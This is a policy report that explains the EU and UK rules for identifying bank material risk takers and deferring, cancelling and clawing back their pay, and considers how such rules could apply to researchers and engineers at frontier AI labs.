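# Applying the bank rules on material risk takers' pay to AI lab researchers and engineers

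## Why banks defer some employees' pay, and what an AI version would have to do

Banks in the United Kingdom and the European Union must identify "material risk takers", the employees whose work materially affects the bank's risk profile, and defer part of their bonuses for several years. The rules are meant to prevent someone who can expose a bank to large losses from collecting the full reward before anyone knows whether the losses will come.

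Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also employ people whose decisions carry large risks. These employees approve training runs, release models and give safety sign-off, the internal decision that a model's risks are acceptable. Should labs have to hold back some of these employees' pay, as banks do with senior bankers, and if so, whose? No jurisdiction currently appears to require this.

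In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* described OpenAI and Anthropic as heading for stock-market listings that could value them in the trillions of dollars, while a leading Anthropic scientist put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Some staff may not respond to money as a pay rule assumes. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for slightly better odds of survival. A pay rule would have to influence colleagues who feel less strongly.

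### What went wrong with bank bonuses

In their joint 2024 consultation paper, *Remuneration reform*, the UK's two bank regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), count bank pay among the factors that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks rewarded short-term profit and took too little account of risks that would later fall on the banks themselves and eventually on taxpayers.

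The fullest statement of the reasoning is the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The Forum, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, became the Financial Stability Board in the month the paper was published. The paper compares two employees who earn a bank the same profit in one year. One is a trader who closes every position by evening, so the bank can lose money only during the day. The other arranges long-term loans, which bring in large fees at the start and can go bad at any time before they are repaid. Many banks would have paid the two about the same.

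Bonuses also rose more easily than they fell. In loss-making years, most employees at most firms still received a significant portion of their boom-year bonuses, unless they had done badly compared with competitors. The Forum thought this worse than a plain salary. An employee who fears falling behind can catch up by taking tail risk (a small chance of a very large loss), because the profit shows immediately and the loss usually doesn't. Employees also have less reason to speak up about colleagues who cause losses if those losses barely affect their own bonuses.

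It is less clear how much of the crisis this explains. The Forum's evidence was largely opinion. In several surveys, over 80 percent of market participants said pay practices had helped risks build up, but few people thought pay was the only cause.

The Forum proposed two remedies and wanted banks to use both. A bank can reduce a bonus at the outset to reflect risks that the employee has taken but that have not yet materialised. It can also make the bonus depend on what happens afterwards. The first remedy relies on risk measures, which are imperfect and open to exploitation by employees. The second does little about rare disasters, especially if the employee expects to leave before one happens. The Forum therefore left a large role to human judgment. It also warned, in a point that seems quite relevant to AI, that a firm that cannot assess an employee's performance in some line of business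 probably cannot assess the risks of that business either, and may want to do less of it.

*Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025), an economics paper, makes a theoretical case that a bonus paid years before a project's results arrive motivates no better than a salary, and that the firm then needs something stronger, such as the power to reclaim bonuses or payment in stock that loses value if the project fails. The Forum was more doubtful about stock, because many banks had already paid their staff that way before 2008. Employees concentrated on hitting the targets that earned them the stock, and most of those below the top executives thought their own work had almost no effect on the share price. Many market participants also thought that share prices overreacted to short-term results.

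The principles then became law in stages. The G20 governments asked for more detail, and in September the Financial Stability Board (2009) published Implementation Standards on topics including board oversight of pay and the link between a firm's total bonus pool and its overall performance. G20 leaders endorsed the principles in London and the standards in Pittsburgh, according to the Financial Stability Board's first peer review. EU legislation followed, and the UK regulators wrote it into their own rulebooks alongside some domestic policies. A later review by the Financial Stability Board found that several jurisdictions had changed their rules since March 2021, mostly to lengthen the minimum period for which banks hold back pay. In 2024, however, the PRA and FCA proposed shortening some of their periods.

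The Forum wanted regulators involved because it did not expect voluntary reform to last. Banks compete for the same people worldwide, and a bank that tightened its pay rules alone would eventually have to return to paying the way other banks do.

### How deferral works

A hypothetical loan officer has a salary of £200,000 and earns a bonus of £100,000 in year 1. The salary is fixed pay, and the bonus is variable pay, which isn't set in advance and also includes most share awards. The UK rules focus on variable pay because regulators see it as the part that can drive excessive risk-taking.

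The bank pays £40,000 of the bonus straight away and defers the other £60,000. Deferral means holding back variable pay already awarded and releasing it over several years. Here, £15,000 vests, or becomes the employee's own, at the end of each of years 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Midway through year 4 the loans go bad, and the bank finds that the officer ignored its lending limits. Two instalments have vested by then and two have not. The bank can cancel the remaining £30,000, which is malus: a cut to deferred pay before its release. It can also demand back some or all of the £70,000 that it has already paid, which is clawback. Malus is much the easier of the two, since the bank still holds the money. (The Forum's 2009 document uses "clawback" for both.)

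A new employer can undo the effect of deferral by compensating a recruit for the deferred pay lost on leaving. The Forum called this a difficult problem because the recruit's pay then no longer depends on how the risks left behind at the old firm turn out.

Deferral of this kind differs from the ordinary vesting of shares at a technology company. Under ordinary vesting, the Forum noted, an employee forfeits unvested shares only by leaving. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the share awards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received in 2025 vest with time and once the registration of the company's stock-market listing takes effect. Neither condition depends on how his decisions turn out.

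Vesting can even discourage employees from quitting over safety concerns. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 because he feared that AI companies were building tools that could destroy humanity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave. Under vesting alone, a colleague who stayed and helped create the danger would have lost nothing unless the share price fell or the company dismissed him.

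Limits on selling shares make employees wait for their money, but they don't give the company power to reduce the award. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and another 35% after the first quarterly results, and must then schedule most sales well in advance. The purpose is to prevent insider trading.

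Bank staff in control functions need separate treatment. A control function is a unit, such as risk management, compliance or internal audit, that is independent of the business it checks. The Forum wanted these employees' pay to be independent of that business too, and high enough to attract capable people and protect their authority.

### Why only some staff, and two ways to choose wrongly

The PRA and FCA describe the people they want to cover as "individuals influencing key decisions". One reason to cover only these people follows from the Forum's observation about shares. If a branch clerk loses deferred pay because the bank made bad property loans, the clerk is poorer and the bank is no safer, because the clerk had no say in the loans. The other reason is the burden of the rules. The UK regulators concluded that their regime had become complex enough to burden firms unduly and perhaps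 to make it harder for the UK to attract and keep talent, and one aim of their 2024 proposals was to cover fewer people.

Any test for choosing whose pay to defer can miss people who create risk or include people who don't, and reducing one error can increase the other. Bank rules combine a role test, based on what a person has authority to decide or manage, with a pay test, based on how much the person earns. To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose an AI lab has 2,000 employees, 40 of whom can materially change its risk. One possible rule covers everyone with a senior title, and another covers everyone paid above a certain level.

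| | Senior titles | Pay threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Employees covered | 30 | 800 |
| Risk creators covered | 20 | 38 |
| Risk creators missed | 20 | 2 |
| Other employees caught | 10 | 762 |

The rule based on titles leaves half of the people who matter with their old incentives, and a lab could make this worse by moving decisions to staff with modest titles. The pay threshold finds nearly everyone who matters, but it also defers the pay of 762 people who have no comparable influence, some of whom may leave. Which error is worse depends on how bad the missed risks are and how much harm the deferral does. For a lab whose models could cause a catastrophe, it seems reasonable to tolerate more wrongly included employees than a bank would, though surely not without limit.

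Tests of individual employees are poorly suited to risks that many people create together. The Forum noted that large numbers of junior employees with bad incentives can each do something insignificant and together harm the firm, so it wanted pay reviews to reach every level of the organisation. Similarly, if a model becomes dangerous through hundreds of small engineering choices, an AI lab may have no single material risk taker.

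### What is different at a frontier lab

A bank's losses fall first on its shareholders and then, if large enough, on taxpayers, whereas the worst harms from an AI model would fall largely on outsiders, and the damages could exceed what the lab can pay. Banks also hold regulatory capital to absorb losses. The amount grows with measured risk, so it helps identify which parts of the bank matter, and labs have no equivalent. Much of the pay at labs is equity, which tends to gain value when the lab releases successful models.

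Liability law could narrow the first of these gaps. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) goes further, proposing that other frontier firms share the damages the responsible firm cannot pay. Both proposals put the cost on companies. Employees would bear it through the value of their shares, a channel the Forum found too weak in banks.

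So an AI version of the bank rule would have to apply to individuals, and it would need a trigger other than the share price for cutting their pay. A falling share price would be a poor trigger in any case, because a lab's shares may fall when it rightly pauses a dangerous project. A breach of safety rules may be a better one. The Forum thought that the law might require observable, verifiable measures of bad outcomes, but it singled out breaches of risk policy and fraud as firm grounds for taking pay back. A lab could similarly cut the deferred pay of someone who bypassed a required safety test, without waiting for a disaster or estimating its financial cost. This would still miss someone who follows every procedure and makes a reckless decision. The deferral would also have to last as long as the harm takes to appear, and to continue after the employee leaves.

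### Existing proposals for AI labs

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply bank-style deferral, malus and clawback to AI lab staff, although there may be one in the law reviews. The application to labs in the following sections is therefore this report's own, and the regulators and researchers cited there are not responsible for it.

Some writers have applied other parts of financial regulation to AI. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an article in Lawfare, proposes an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the organisations that police US stockbrokers and exchanges. The published summary mentions compulsory expert testing of AI models before release, but not pay.

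*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post that does not use the banking model, argues that a lab pausing work on dangerous models risks losing its best researchers to rivals that continue, which gives labs a reason never to pause. The post suggests warning staff early, giving them other projects or even offering years of paid leave. One commenter adds that labs should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value if the work stops.

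*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the nearest thing to a bank pay rule. It points out that nearly all staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in equity, including the people who judge whether a model is safe to build or release. Raising a safety concern could cost these evaluators a lot of money, so the post proposes paying them in cash to remove the conflict of interest. This is closer to the bank rule for control functions than to deferral, because it aims to separate evaluators' pay from the success of what they evaluate.

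One commenter on the post raises the serious objection that an evaluator who stands to lose money gives a more credible warning, and that colleagues may listen more readily to someone who shares their stake in the company. Another commenter answers that a company has a broken system for managing risk if its response to a risk estimate depends on the evaluator's personal sacrifice. The first commenter agrees, doubts that labs will have a working system, and still favours cash.

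Cost is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. But this argument holds only if the lab can identify them. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the company would have to define very clearly who evaluates risk and who makes the go or no-go decisions based on those evaluations.

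## The EU test for identifying bank risk takers

A company must identify the people who evaluate and approve risks before it can treat them differently. EU law gives banks a detailed method for doing this, which each bank applies to its own staff. Better Regulation's *The identification process* (2021) reproduces the guidelines on this method from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts much of the detail of bank regulation. Every year, a bank must identify all staff whose work has or may have a material impact on its risk profile. If the EU criteria would miss any of them, the bank must add its own.

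Those criteria come from two laws. *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Directive, contains the basic groups and the pay rules that apply to them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/923* (2021), which the EBA drafted, adds more detailed criteria based on role and pay. An employee who meets any one of the criteria is a material risk taker, or "identified staff" in the EU's term. The UK moved away from these criteria in October 2025.

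### The three groups in the Directive

Article 92(3), in the part of the Directive headed *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, lists three groups that every bank has to include:

- all members of the management body (the bank's board or boards) and senior management;
- staff with managerial responsibility for a control function or a material business unit;
- staff who earned at least €500,000 in the previous year, and at least as much as the average for the management body and senior management, if they work in a material business unit and their work significantly affects that unit's risk.

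A business unit is material if the bank has allocated at least 2% of its internal capital to the unit, if the bank otherwise judges the unit material to that capital, or if the unit is a core business line. Internal capital is the capital that the bank itself thinks it needs to cover its risks. Staff have "managerial responsibility" if they head a unit or control function and answer directly to the management body, one of its members or senior management. In large banks, the heads of subordinate units who report to such a manager also have it.

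Highly paid employees belong to the third group only if they also significantly affect their unit's risk. To decide whether an employee does, the bank must consider the unit's risk profile and limits, how it distributes capital across the bank, the indicators it uses to monitor risk, the performance targets it sets, and the employee's duties and authority.

### Identification by role

Article 5 of the Regulation extends the test beyond senior managers, beginning with the heads of ten functions: legal affairs, accounting policies, finance, economic analysis, the prevention of money laundering and terrorist financing, human resources, pay policy, information technology, information security, and the outsourcing of critical functions. Most of these people never make loans or trades, but the European Commission included them because decisions in support functions can expose a bank to serious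 operational risks. For example, a botched software upgrade can lock customers out of their accounts.

The test also covers the managers responsible for the risk categories in the Directive and the voting members of committees that manage those risks. The categories include credit, market, operational and liquidity risk.

For lending, the test covers anyone who can take, approve or veto a decision on a credit exposure worth at least €5 million and at least 0.5% of the bank's Common Equity Tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses first. For a bank with €8 billion of core capital, the threshold is €40 million. For a bank with €400 million, 0.5% is only €2 million, so the €5 million minimum applies. The Commission added this minimum, which affects only banks with less than €1 billion of core capital, to avoid burdening small banks disproportionately.

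The test also covers voting members of a committee with this authority. This seems sensible, since otherwise a bank could avoid identifying anyone by having a committee decide every large loan. The power to veto a loan is treated the same as the power to approve one, so the test also covers people whose job is to stop bad loans.

The trading limits work similarly, but the measure depends on how the bank calculates its capital requirements. If it uses the regulators' standard method, the test covers people who can approve or veto trades whose combined capital requirement for market risk is at least 0.5% of the bank's core capital. If it uses its own approved model, the threshold is 5% of its internal limit on "value at risk" at the 99th percentile, the loss that, according to the model, the bank should exceed only 1% of the time. A vote on a committee that makes these decisions is again enough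 to meet the test. Banks with small trading books that qualify for a separate exemption don't apply this criterion.

Many people who each have authority below these limits can still create a large risk together. The Regulation therefore identifies the head of a group as a risk taker if its members can individually commit the bank to transactions and their combined authority reaches the lending or trading threshold. This partly addresses the Financial Stability Forum's worry about large numbers of junior employees with bad incentives. It gives their manager a reason to watch the total, but it doesn't apply to the juniors' own bonuses.

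The last role criterion covers anyone who can approve or veto the introduction of a new product, alone or as a voting member of a committee. It sets no minimum size, so it would be easier to apply to an AI lab than the lending and trading limits.

### Identification by pay

Article 6 of the Regulation also covers anyone whose total pay for the previous financial year was €750,000 or more. In a bank with over 1,000 staff, it also covers the best-paid 0.3%, rounded up to the next whole number. A bank with 12,000 employees would identify its 36 highest earners, even if some of them earned far less than €750,000.

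The Commission reasoned that pay typically depends on how much an employee contributes to the bank's business objectives, and that someone who contributes a lot probably affects its risks too. This is plausible for a trader whose bonus rises with trading profits, but weaker for an employee with rare technical skills, who may earn a lot simply because other firms want to hire them. The Commission allowed for such cases by letting banks rebut the presumption that a highly paid employee is a material risk taker.

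The presumption explains why there are two thresholds in euros. A bank includes an employee who earns €600,000 under the Directive's third group only if it finds that their work has a significant impact on risk, though the employee may meet another criterion. The bank must include an employee who earns €800,000 unless it can show that they have no such impact.

When banks compare pay with the thresholds, they count it before tax and as a full-time equivalent, so someone working half-time for €400,000 counts as earning €800,000. They value deferred bonuses at the date of award and ignore any later reduction through malus or clawback, so a bank can't bring an employee below the threshold by deferring more of the bonus. A banking group applying the €750,000 criterion across the whole group must include pay from all the entities covered, but the 0.3% criterion applies only within each individual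 bank.

### Excluding a high earner

A bank can ask to exclude someone whom it has identified only because of their pay. It must show that the person works only in business units that are not material, or that their work has no significant impact on the risk profile of a material unit. The role criteria have no equivalent procedure, so a head of information security is a material risk taker even if they have never caused a problem.

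A bank needs its supervisor's approval before it excludes anyone. The Commission wanted this so that banks would apply the criteria effectively and consistently. Another reason to require approval is the bank's conflict of interest. Deferring pay makes a job offer less attractive, so a bank competing for a star employee benefits from concluding that the employee poses no risk. Banks must also keep records of their assessments, including those of the people they exclude, for supervisors and auditors to review.

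For an employee paid €1 million or more, the supervisor can approve an exclusion only in exceptional circumstances, meaning "unusual and very infrequent or far beyond what is usual". The circumstances must relate to the individual employee, and the bank must demonstrate them. The national supervisor must inform the EBA before approving the exclusion, and the EBA can then check whether supervisors in different countries apply the same standard.

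To exclude an employee paid below €1 million, the bank has to prove only that the employee has no material impact. Above €1 million, the extra condition means this proof is not enough, so a bank could fail to exclude someone who has no material impact. The EU seems to have accepted that error to make it difficult for banks to exempt their best-paid staff.

### Four employees of an invented bank

Suppose a bank has 12,000 employees, €8 billion of core capital and a value-at-risk limit of €20 million for its trading book. It uses its own approved model for market risk. The lending threshold is then €40 million, and the trading threshold is €1 million of value at risk. The employees below have no authority beyond what the table shows, and only the analyst is among the 36 highest earners.

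| Employee | Total pay | Bonus included | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending-committee member | €140,000 | €30,000 | One of nine votes on loans of up to €60 million | Identified by role |
| Analyst | €820,000 | €400,000 | None | Identified by pay, but the bank may seek an exclusion |
| Head of information technology | €220,000 | €60,000 | Runs the function | Identified by role |
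| Junior trader | €95,000 | €20,000 | Can trade up to €200,000 of value at risk | Not identified |

The lending-committee member is a straightforward case. Her pay is irrelevant, and so is the fact that the other eight members can outvote her.

The analyst writes forecasts that traders use, but he can't approve a trade or set a limit. The bank could apply to exclude him by arguing that he has no significant impact on a material unit. The supervisor might reasonably hesitate, because traders may take large positions based on his forecasts, and formal authority is only one of the factors the bank has to consider. If he earned €1,050,000, the bank would also have to show exceptional circumstances. His lack of authority probably wouldn't qualify, since it is normal for an analyst. If he earned €400,000 and was not among the 36 highest earners, the EU criteria would not identify him, even if his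 forecasts were just as influential.

The head of information technology qualifies as a risk taker just by running the function. An engineer who works for her may be able to take down the payment system with a careless software change, but the criteria concentrate on the person in charge. The bank could cover the engineer only by adding a criterion of its own.

The junior trader's €200,000 limit is a fifth of the threshold. If he is one of six traders on a desk, all with the same limit, and the bank does not calculate value at risk for the whole desk, it must add up their limits. The total is €1.2 million, which is above the threshold, so the bank must identify the head of the desk as a material risk taker. The trader himself stays outside the rules even if he could hide trades and lose far more than €200,000, because the criterion depends on what the bank has authorised him to do.

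### What identification leads to

Article 94 of the Directive requires a bank to defer at least 40% of a material risk taker's variable pay for at least four to five years, and at least 60% if the amount is "particularly high". The Directive gives no figure for what counts as particularly high. For the management body and senior management of significant banks, the minimum deferral period is five years. Deferred pay can vest gradually during the period, but no faster than in equal proportions.

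At least half of variable pay must be in shares or similar instruments, such as certain bonds that lose value when the bank gets into trouble. This minimum applies separately to the deferred part and the upfront part, and the employee must hold the instruments for a time before selling them.

In the invented bank, the head of information technology has a bonus of €60,000. The bank must defer at least €24,000 of it, and no more than €6,000 of that can vest each year over a four-year period. If the bank does only the minimum, she receives €36,000 immediately, €18,000 in shares and €18,000 in cash.

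All variable pay can be subject to malus or clawback. Each bank sets its own criteria. These must cover people who took part in or were responsible for conduct that caused the bank significant losses, and people who failed to meet standards of fitness and propriety.

The Directive also restricts some ways around deferral. Employees must promise not to personally hedge or insure themselves against a cut in their pay. If a bank compensates a recruit for pay lost at a previous employer, the package must fit the new bank's long-term interests, including its deferral and clawback arrangements. The recruit still has some money at risk, but at the new bank rather than the old one. Banks may guarantee bonuses only exceptionally, and only for new staff in their first year. A separate rule caps bonuses relative to salary.

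An employee's variable pay is exempt from deferral and from payment in shares if it is no more than €50,000 a year and no more than a third of their total pay. The lending-committee member is exempt, since her €30,000 bonus is about 21% of her pay, but the head of information technology is not, because her bonus is above €50,000. Banks with average assets of €5 billion or less over the previous four years are also generally exempt, unless they count as large for other reasons. Governments can adjust the €5 billion threshold within limits.

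Because of the exemption, the committee member can help to approve a €60 million loan and have no pay deferred. The analyst approves nothing, yet the bank must defer at least €160,000 of his bonus, or €240,000 if it counts as particularly high, unless the supervisor agrees to exclude him. Identifying the right people is therefore only part of the task, because there is little pay to defer when an important decision-maker earns a small bonus. The bank can still claw back the committee member's bonus after paying it. An EU country could close this gap by removing the exemption for certain staff because of their responsibilities or local pay practices.

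### The pay of control staff

Article 92(2) requires banks to pay control staff according to the objectives of their own function, regardless of how well the business they check performs. A risk officer who reviews mortgage lending could earn a bonus for finding faulty applications early, but not for the number or profitability of the mortgages sold. The board's remuneration committee, or the supervisory side of the board if there is no committee, directly oversees the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers.

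This does not exempt control staff from the rest of the regime. The head of risk management is a material risk taker under the second group in the Directive and faces deferral like other material risk takers. Unless the small-bonus exemption applies, at least half of the head of risk's bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, whose value depends partly on the performance of the whole bank. That seems hard to reconcile fully with independence, because the head of risk oversees the whole bank. The proposal to pay AI risk evaluators entirely in cash would go further than the EU rule in protecting independence.

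### How many people banks identify

The EBA's *High earners Dashboard* (2026) covers people who earned €1 million or more in 2024. Banks and the investment firms that follow bank pay rules had 2,266 such people and identified 2,032 of them (89.7%) as material risk takers. The share varied a good deal between business areas.

| Business area | High earners | Identified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management body, supervisory function | 13 | 13 | 100.0% |
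| Management body, management function | 586 | 563 | 96.1% |
| Investment banking | 904 | 801 | 88.6% |
| Retail banking | 262 | 235 | 89.7% |
| Asset management | 107 | 64 | 59.8% |
| Corporate functions | 219 | 196 | 89.5% |
| Independent control functions | 53 | 49 | 92.5% |
| All other | 122 | 111 | 91.0% |

That leaves 234 people who earned at least €1 million and were not identified, which is surprising because an exclusion at this level requires exceptional circumstances. Banks may have missed some of them because they can apply the pay criteria using bonuses awarded in the previous year, which don't reflect a recent rise in pay. Others may be asset managers within a banking group who come under separate pay rules for investment funds. The 23 unidentified members of management bodies are more puzzling, because the Directive covers all members regardless of pay. They may sit on the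 boards of subsidiaries, or the data may contain errors.

Other investment firms, which follow a separate directive, identified 229 of their 288 high earners (79.5%) as risk takers. For banks and investment firms combined, the share rose from 80.6% in 2019 to about 88.5% in 2024.

These figures are of little use for judging how well the role criteria work. Everyone counted in them earns more than €750,000, so the pay criteria would normally catch them whatever their role. The dashboard leaves out material risk takers who earn less than €1 million, such as the lending-committee member and the head of information technology in the example. It also cannot show how many people with real influence over risk the banks failed to identify.

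When it published the figures, the EBA said it would simplify its data templates and change how often it collects and publishes pay data. It blamed data-quality problems for delays to its broader benchmarking report. The EU does not appear to have revised the identification criteria in 2025 or 2026, and the 2021 Regulation remains in force.

A related change may make the role criteria easier to check. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance* (2025), the latest amendments to the Directive require banks to write a statement of the role and duties of each member of the management body, senior manager and holder of a key function, and to map how these people's duties fit together. A supervisor could compare the map with a bank's list of material risk takers and ask about anyone missing from the list, although neither document would identify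 an analyst or engineer whose influence is informal.

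## The UK test after the October 2025 reform

Until October 2025, UK banks used much the same criteria as EU banks, because the PRA had copied them into its rulebook and converted the thresholds into pounds. The two UK regulators then removed the pay test from the binding rules but kept the role test. The final rules, set out in the PRA's policy statement *PS21/25* (2025), also shortened the time that senior bankers wait for their bonuses. Most of the reasoning is in the previous year's joint consultation paper, the PRA's *CP16/24* (2024).

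### Why the regulators dropped the pay thresholds

The old rulebook contained the EU's three pay criteria, with £660,000 in place of €750,000. The PRA deleted all three. It now expects a bank only to consider whether any of its best-paid 0.3% whom the role criteria have not already identified could have a material impact on its risk. This expectation is in the PRA's supervisory statement *Remuneration* (2025), usually called SS2/17. The statement explains how the PRA expects banks to comply but is not binding like a rule, so a bank has more discretion over the result.

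The PRA argued that pay can indicate how much risk a role involves, "but not definitively so". It thought the £660,000 threshold was a particularly poor indicator in the UK. The figure came from an EU rule meant to work across countries with very different pay levels, and the UK had accounted for a large majority of the EU's €1 million earners. A fixed amount also catches more people as pay rises, even if nobody's job changes. The 0.3% criterion avoids this, but the number of people to consider depends only on the size of the workforce, regardless of whether the bank trades derivatives or just lends to homeowners.

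The regulators' best evidence was banks' requests to exclude high earners. Most of these requests concerned people paid more than £660,000, and few concerned people in the top 0.3%. The PRA inferred that the fixed threshold might be catching the wrong people. That is a reasonable reading, but banks may also have asked less often about their best-paid staff because they expected a refusal. The building societies' trade association agreed with the regulators. Morton (2025) wrote in *BSA Response to the PRA and FCA’s joint consultation CP16/24* that the pay criteria could include many people who pose no material risk.

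The PRA did not change the role criteria because it judged that they broadly identify the people with the most influence over decisions. Most material risk takers meet these criteria. At 20 large firms in 2023, about 20% of material risk takers qualified through pay alone. But this figure doesn't measure how many influential people the role criteria miss, and the regulators gave no estimate.

### What replaced prior approval

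Under the old rules, as in the EU, a bank needed approval to exclude a high earner. Twelve large firms proposed 450 such exclusions for 2023, and supervisors had to review them. The bank now makes the decision itself, and the PRA relies on senior people inside the bank and on records it can ask to see.

The supervisory side of the board must approve the bank's method for identifying risk takers and oversee its use. If the bank has a remuneration committee, that committee does this and involves the risk committee. The chief risk officer, or whoever else is responsible for the bank's risk controls, oversees the method and the decisions about the top 0.3%. The PRA first proposed "active involvement" by this person, but changed this to oversight after two respondents called the work operational. The officer can delegate the work but remains responsible for overseeing it.

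When a bank decides not to identify a high earner as a material risk taker, it should record the person's role, the reasons, and who made the decision. Banks with average assets above £50 billion send the PRA a list of their material risk takers every year. Most smaller banks keep a list and provide it if the PRA asks. These lists show only the people the bank has included, so a supervisor who wants to know about exclusions has to request the records of those decisions.

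The PRA also expects banks to identify anyone whose activities can expose the bank to a material level of risk, even if that person meets none of the criteria. It gives the example of a foreign exchange trader who works without a value-at-risk limit and so cannot exceed the trading threshold. This duty predates the reform, but it matters more now that banks identify fewer people automatically because of their pay.

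SS2/17 lists factors for judging the highest earners, including how many risk takers sit above the person in the management chain and whether the person can commit the bank's money without further authorisation. A bank should also consider whether the person makes important decisions about models, manages major technology projects, or shapes trading strategy without trading. The items on models and technology projects seem closest to the work of an AI lab's engineers. However, banks apply the list to people already identified by their high pay, so a bank would have to identify a modestly paid modeller under the general duty.

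Suppose the invented bank from the previous section were British and paid the same amounts in pounds. Its analyst, on £820,000, is among the 36 highest earners, so the bank has to consider identifying him. His influence on trading strategy through his forecasts counts in favour, but the bank can now exclude him without asking anyone outside the bank. If he ranked fiftieth on the same pay, the old threshold would have covered him, but now the bank would identify him only under its general duty.

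The PRA acknowledged that banks may exclude people who affect their risk, but it expected the role criteria and the stronger internal checks to deal with this. The internal checks deserve only moderate weight because the bank has a conflict of interest. It would help to have a chief risk officer with real independence, and for the bank to know that a supervisor may later read the file. An AI lab that copied the arrangement would need both safeguards.

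### How much pay banks now defer

For a bonus of £1 million, the bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). It must spread the total of £468,000 over at least four years. Before the reform, the bank had to defer 60% of the whole bonus, or £600,000.

Under the old method, the 60% deferral rate applied to the entire bonus once it passed £500,000. This created a cliff edge, so an employee with a bonus of £505,000 received £95,000 less up front than one with a bonus of £495,000. The PRA had proposed only to raise the threshold to £660,000, but it adopted the gradual calculation after respondents pointed out that the cliff edge would remain.

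The minimum deferral period is now four years for every material risk taker whose pay the bank must defer. The largest change is for senior managers, who answer to regulators for stated parts of a bank under the Senior Managers Regime. The better-paid among them previously waited seven years for their deferred pay to vest in full, and none of it vested until the third. They then had to hold deferred shares for another six to 12 months, which is why the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) described a cut from eight years to four.

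In the consultation, the PRA proposed deferral periods of five years for senior managers and four for everyone else, calling the distinction "crucial" to the link between seniority and accountability. Less than a year later, it dropped the distinction. It argued that a single period was simpler and closer to practice abroad, and that longer clawback and the Senior Managers Regime would still hold senior people to account.

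The table shows how much of a £1 million bonus awarded to a better-paid senior manager is still subject to malus after each year's instalment vests. It assumes that the bank defers the minimum and releases it in equal instalments as early as the rules allow.

| Years after award | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
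| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

If a problem is discovered three and a half years after the award, the bank can cancel £117,000, compared with £480,000 under the old rules. A manager who has left can lose only the remaining instalments, but one who stays can lose more because the PRA lets banks cut awards from years other than the one in which the failure happened. With the same bonus every year, a manager who stays would have £1.17 million outstanding just after each award, down from £3 million.

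The employee can also receive more cash immediately. At least half of the bonus must still be in shares or similar instruments, but the bank no longer has to split each part, upfront and deferred, equally between cash and shares. It could pay the whole deferred £468,000 in shares and add £32,000 of shares up front, leaving £500,000 in immediate cash, compared with the old limit of £200,000. The PRA justifies this change by arguing that deferred shares respond more to the bank's performance than deferred cash does. Employees must still hold upfront shares for at least a year, but deferred shares no longer need a holding period after they vest. Banks may also pay dividends and interest on deferred pay.

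Clawback is harder to use than malus, but it lasts longer than deferral. For risk takers subject to deferral, clawback runs for at least seven years from the award, and a bank can extend it to ten years for senior managers.

### The exemption from deferral

A material risk taker is exempt from deferral and from payment in shares if total pay is no more than £660,000 and variable pay is no more than 33% of the total. The old exemption applied only to people with variable pay of no more than £44,000.

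Under the 33% condition, someone with a salary of £430,000 and a bonus of £210,000 is exempt, because the bonus is just under 33% of total pay, but someone with a salary of £100,000 and a bonus of £60,000 is not. The PRA reasons that an employee who depends heavily on a bonus has more reason to take imprudent risks. It rejected requests from several respondents for a limit of 40% or a fixed limit of £220,000 on variable pay.

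The invented bank's head of information technology, with total pay of £220,000 and a bonus of £60,000, would now be exempt in the UK, but not under the EU rule. She would still be a material risk taker, but the bank could pay her whole bonus at once in cash. If a bank does not defer a bonus, the minimum clawback period can be as short as one year.

### How long bank failures take to surface

The PRA's main evidence for a four-year period is its own analysis of how long large banks took to discover that a decision had turned out badly. The banks discovered 70% of adverse outcomes within four years and fewer than half within three. Some respondents asked for a three-year period, and one respondent supplied data from selected firms in which many problems emerged within three years. The PRA settled on four years, citing its finding that banks discovered fewer than half of adverse outcomes within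 three.

This analysis measures time from the decision. A bank usually awards the bonus later, at the end of the performance year, so a four-year deferral ends slightly more than four years after the decision.

The figures come from returns that large firms filed between 2018 and 2022. PRA staff had to make assumptions and match data from two sets of reports, and they called the findings "indicative rather than definitive". The data also have a bias that the PRA does not discuss. They include only problems that banks had already found, so they would miss a bad decision from 2017 that surfaces in 2030. The true share discovered within four years is therefore probably below 70%. The percentages also seem to count events rather than losses, although problems that take a long time to surface can be very large. The PRA's own example is payment protection insurance, which banks mis-sold to customers.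 They faced fines and compensation costs between 2011 and 2017 for activities under way at least a decade earlier.

Deferred pay vests gradually, so the 70% figure overstates the protection that deferral gives. If banks discovered 70% of problems within four years and fewer than half within three, they discovered more than a fifth of all problems during the fourth year. By the time they discovered those, an employee on the fastest schedule would already have received three-quarters of the deferred money.

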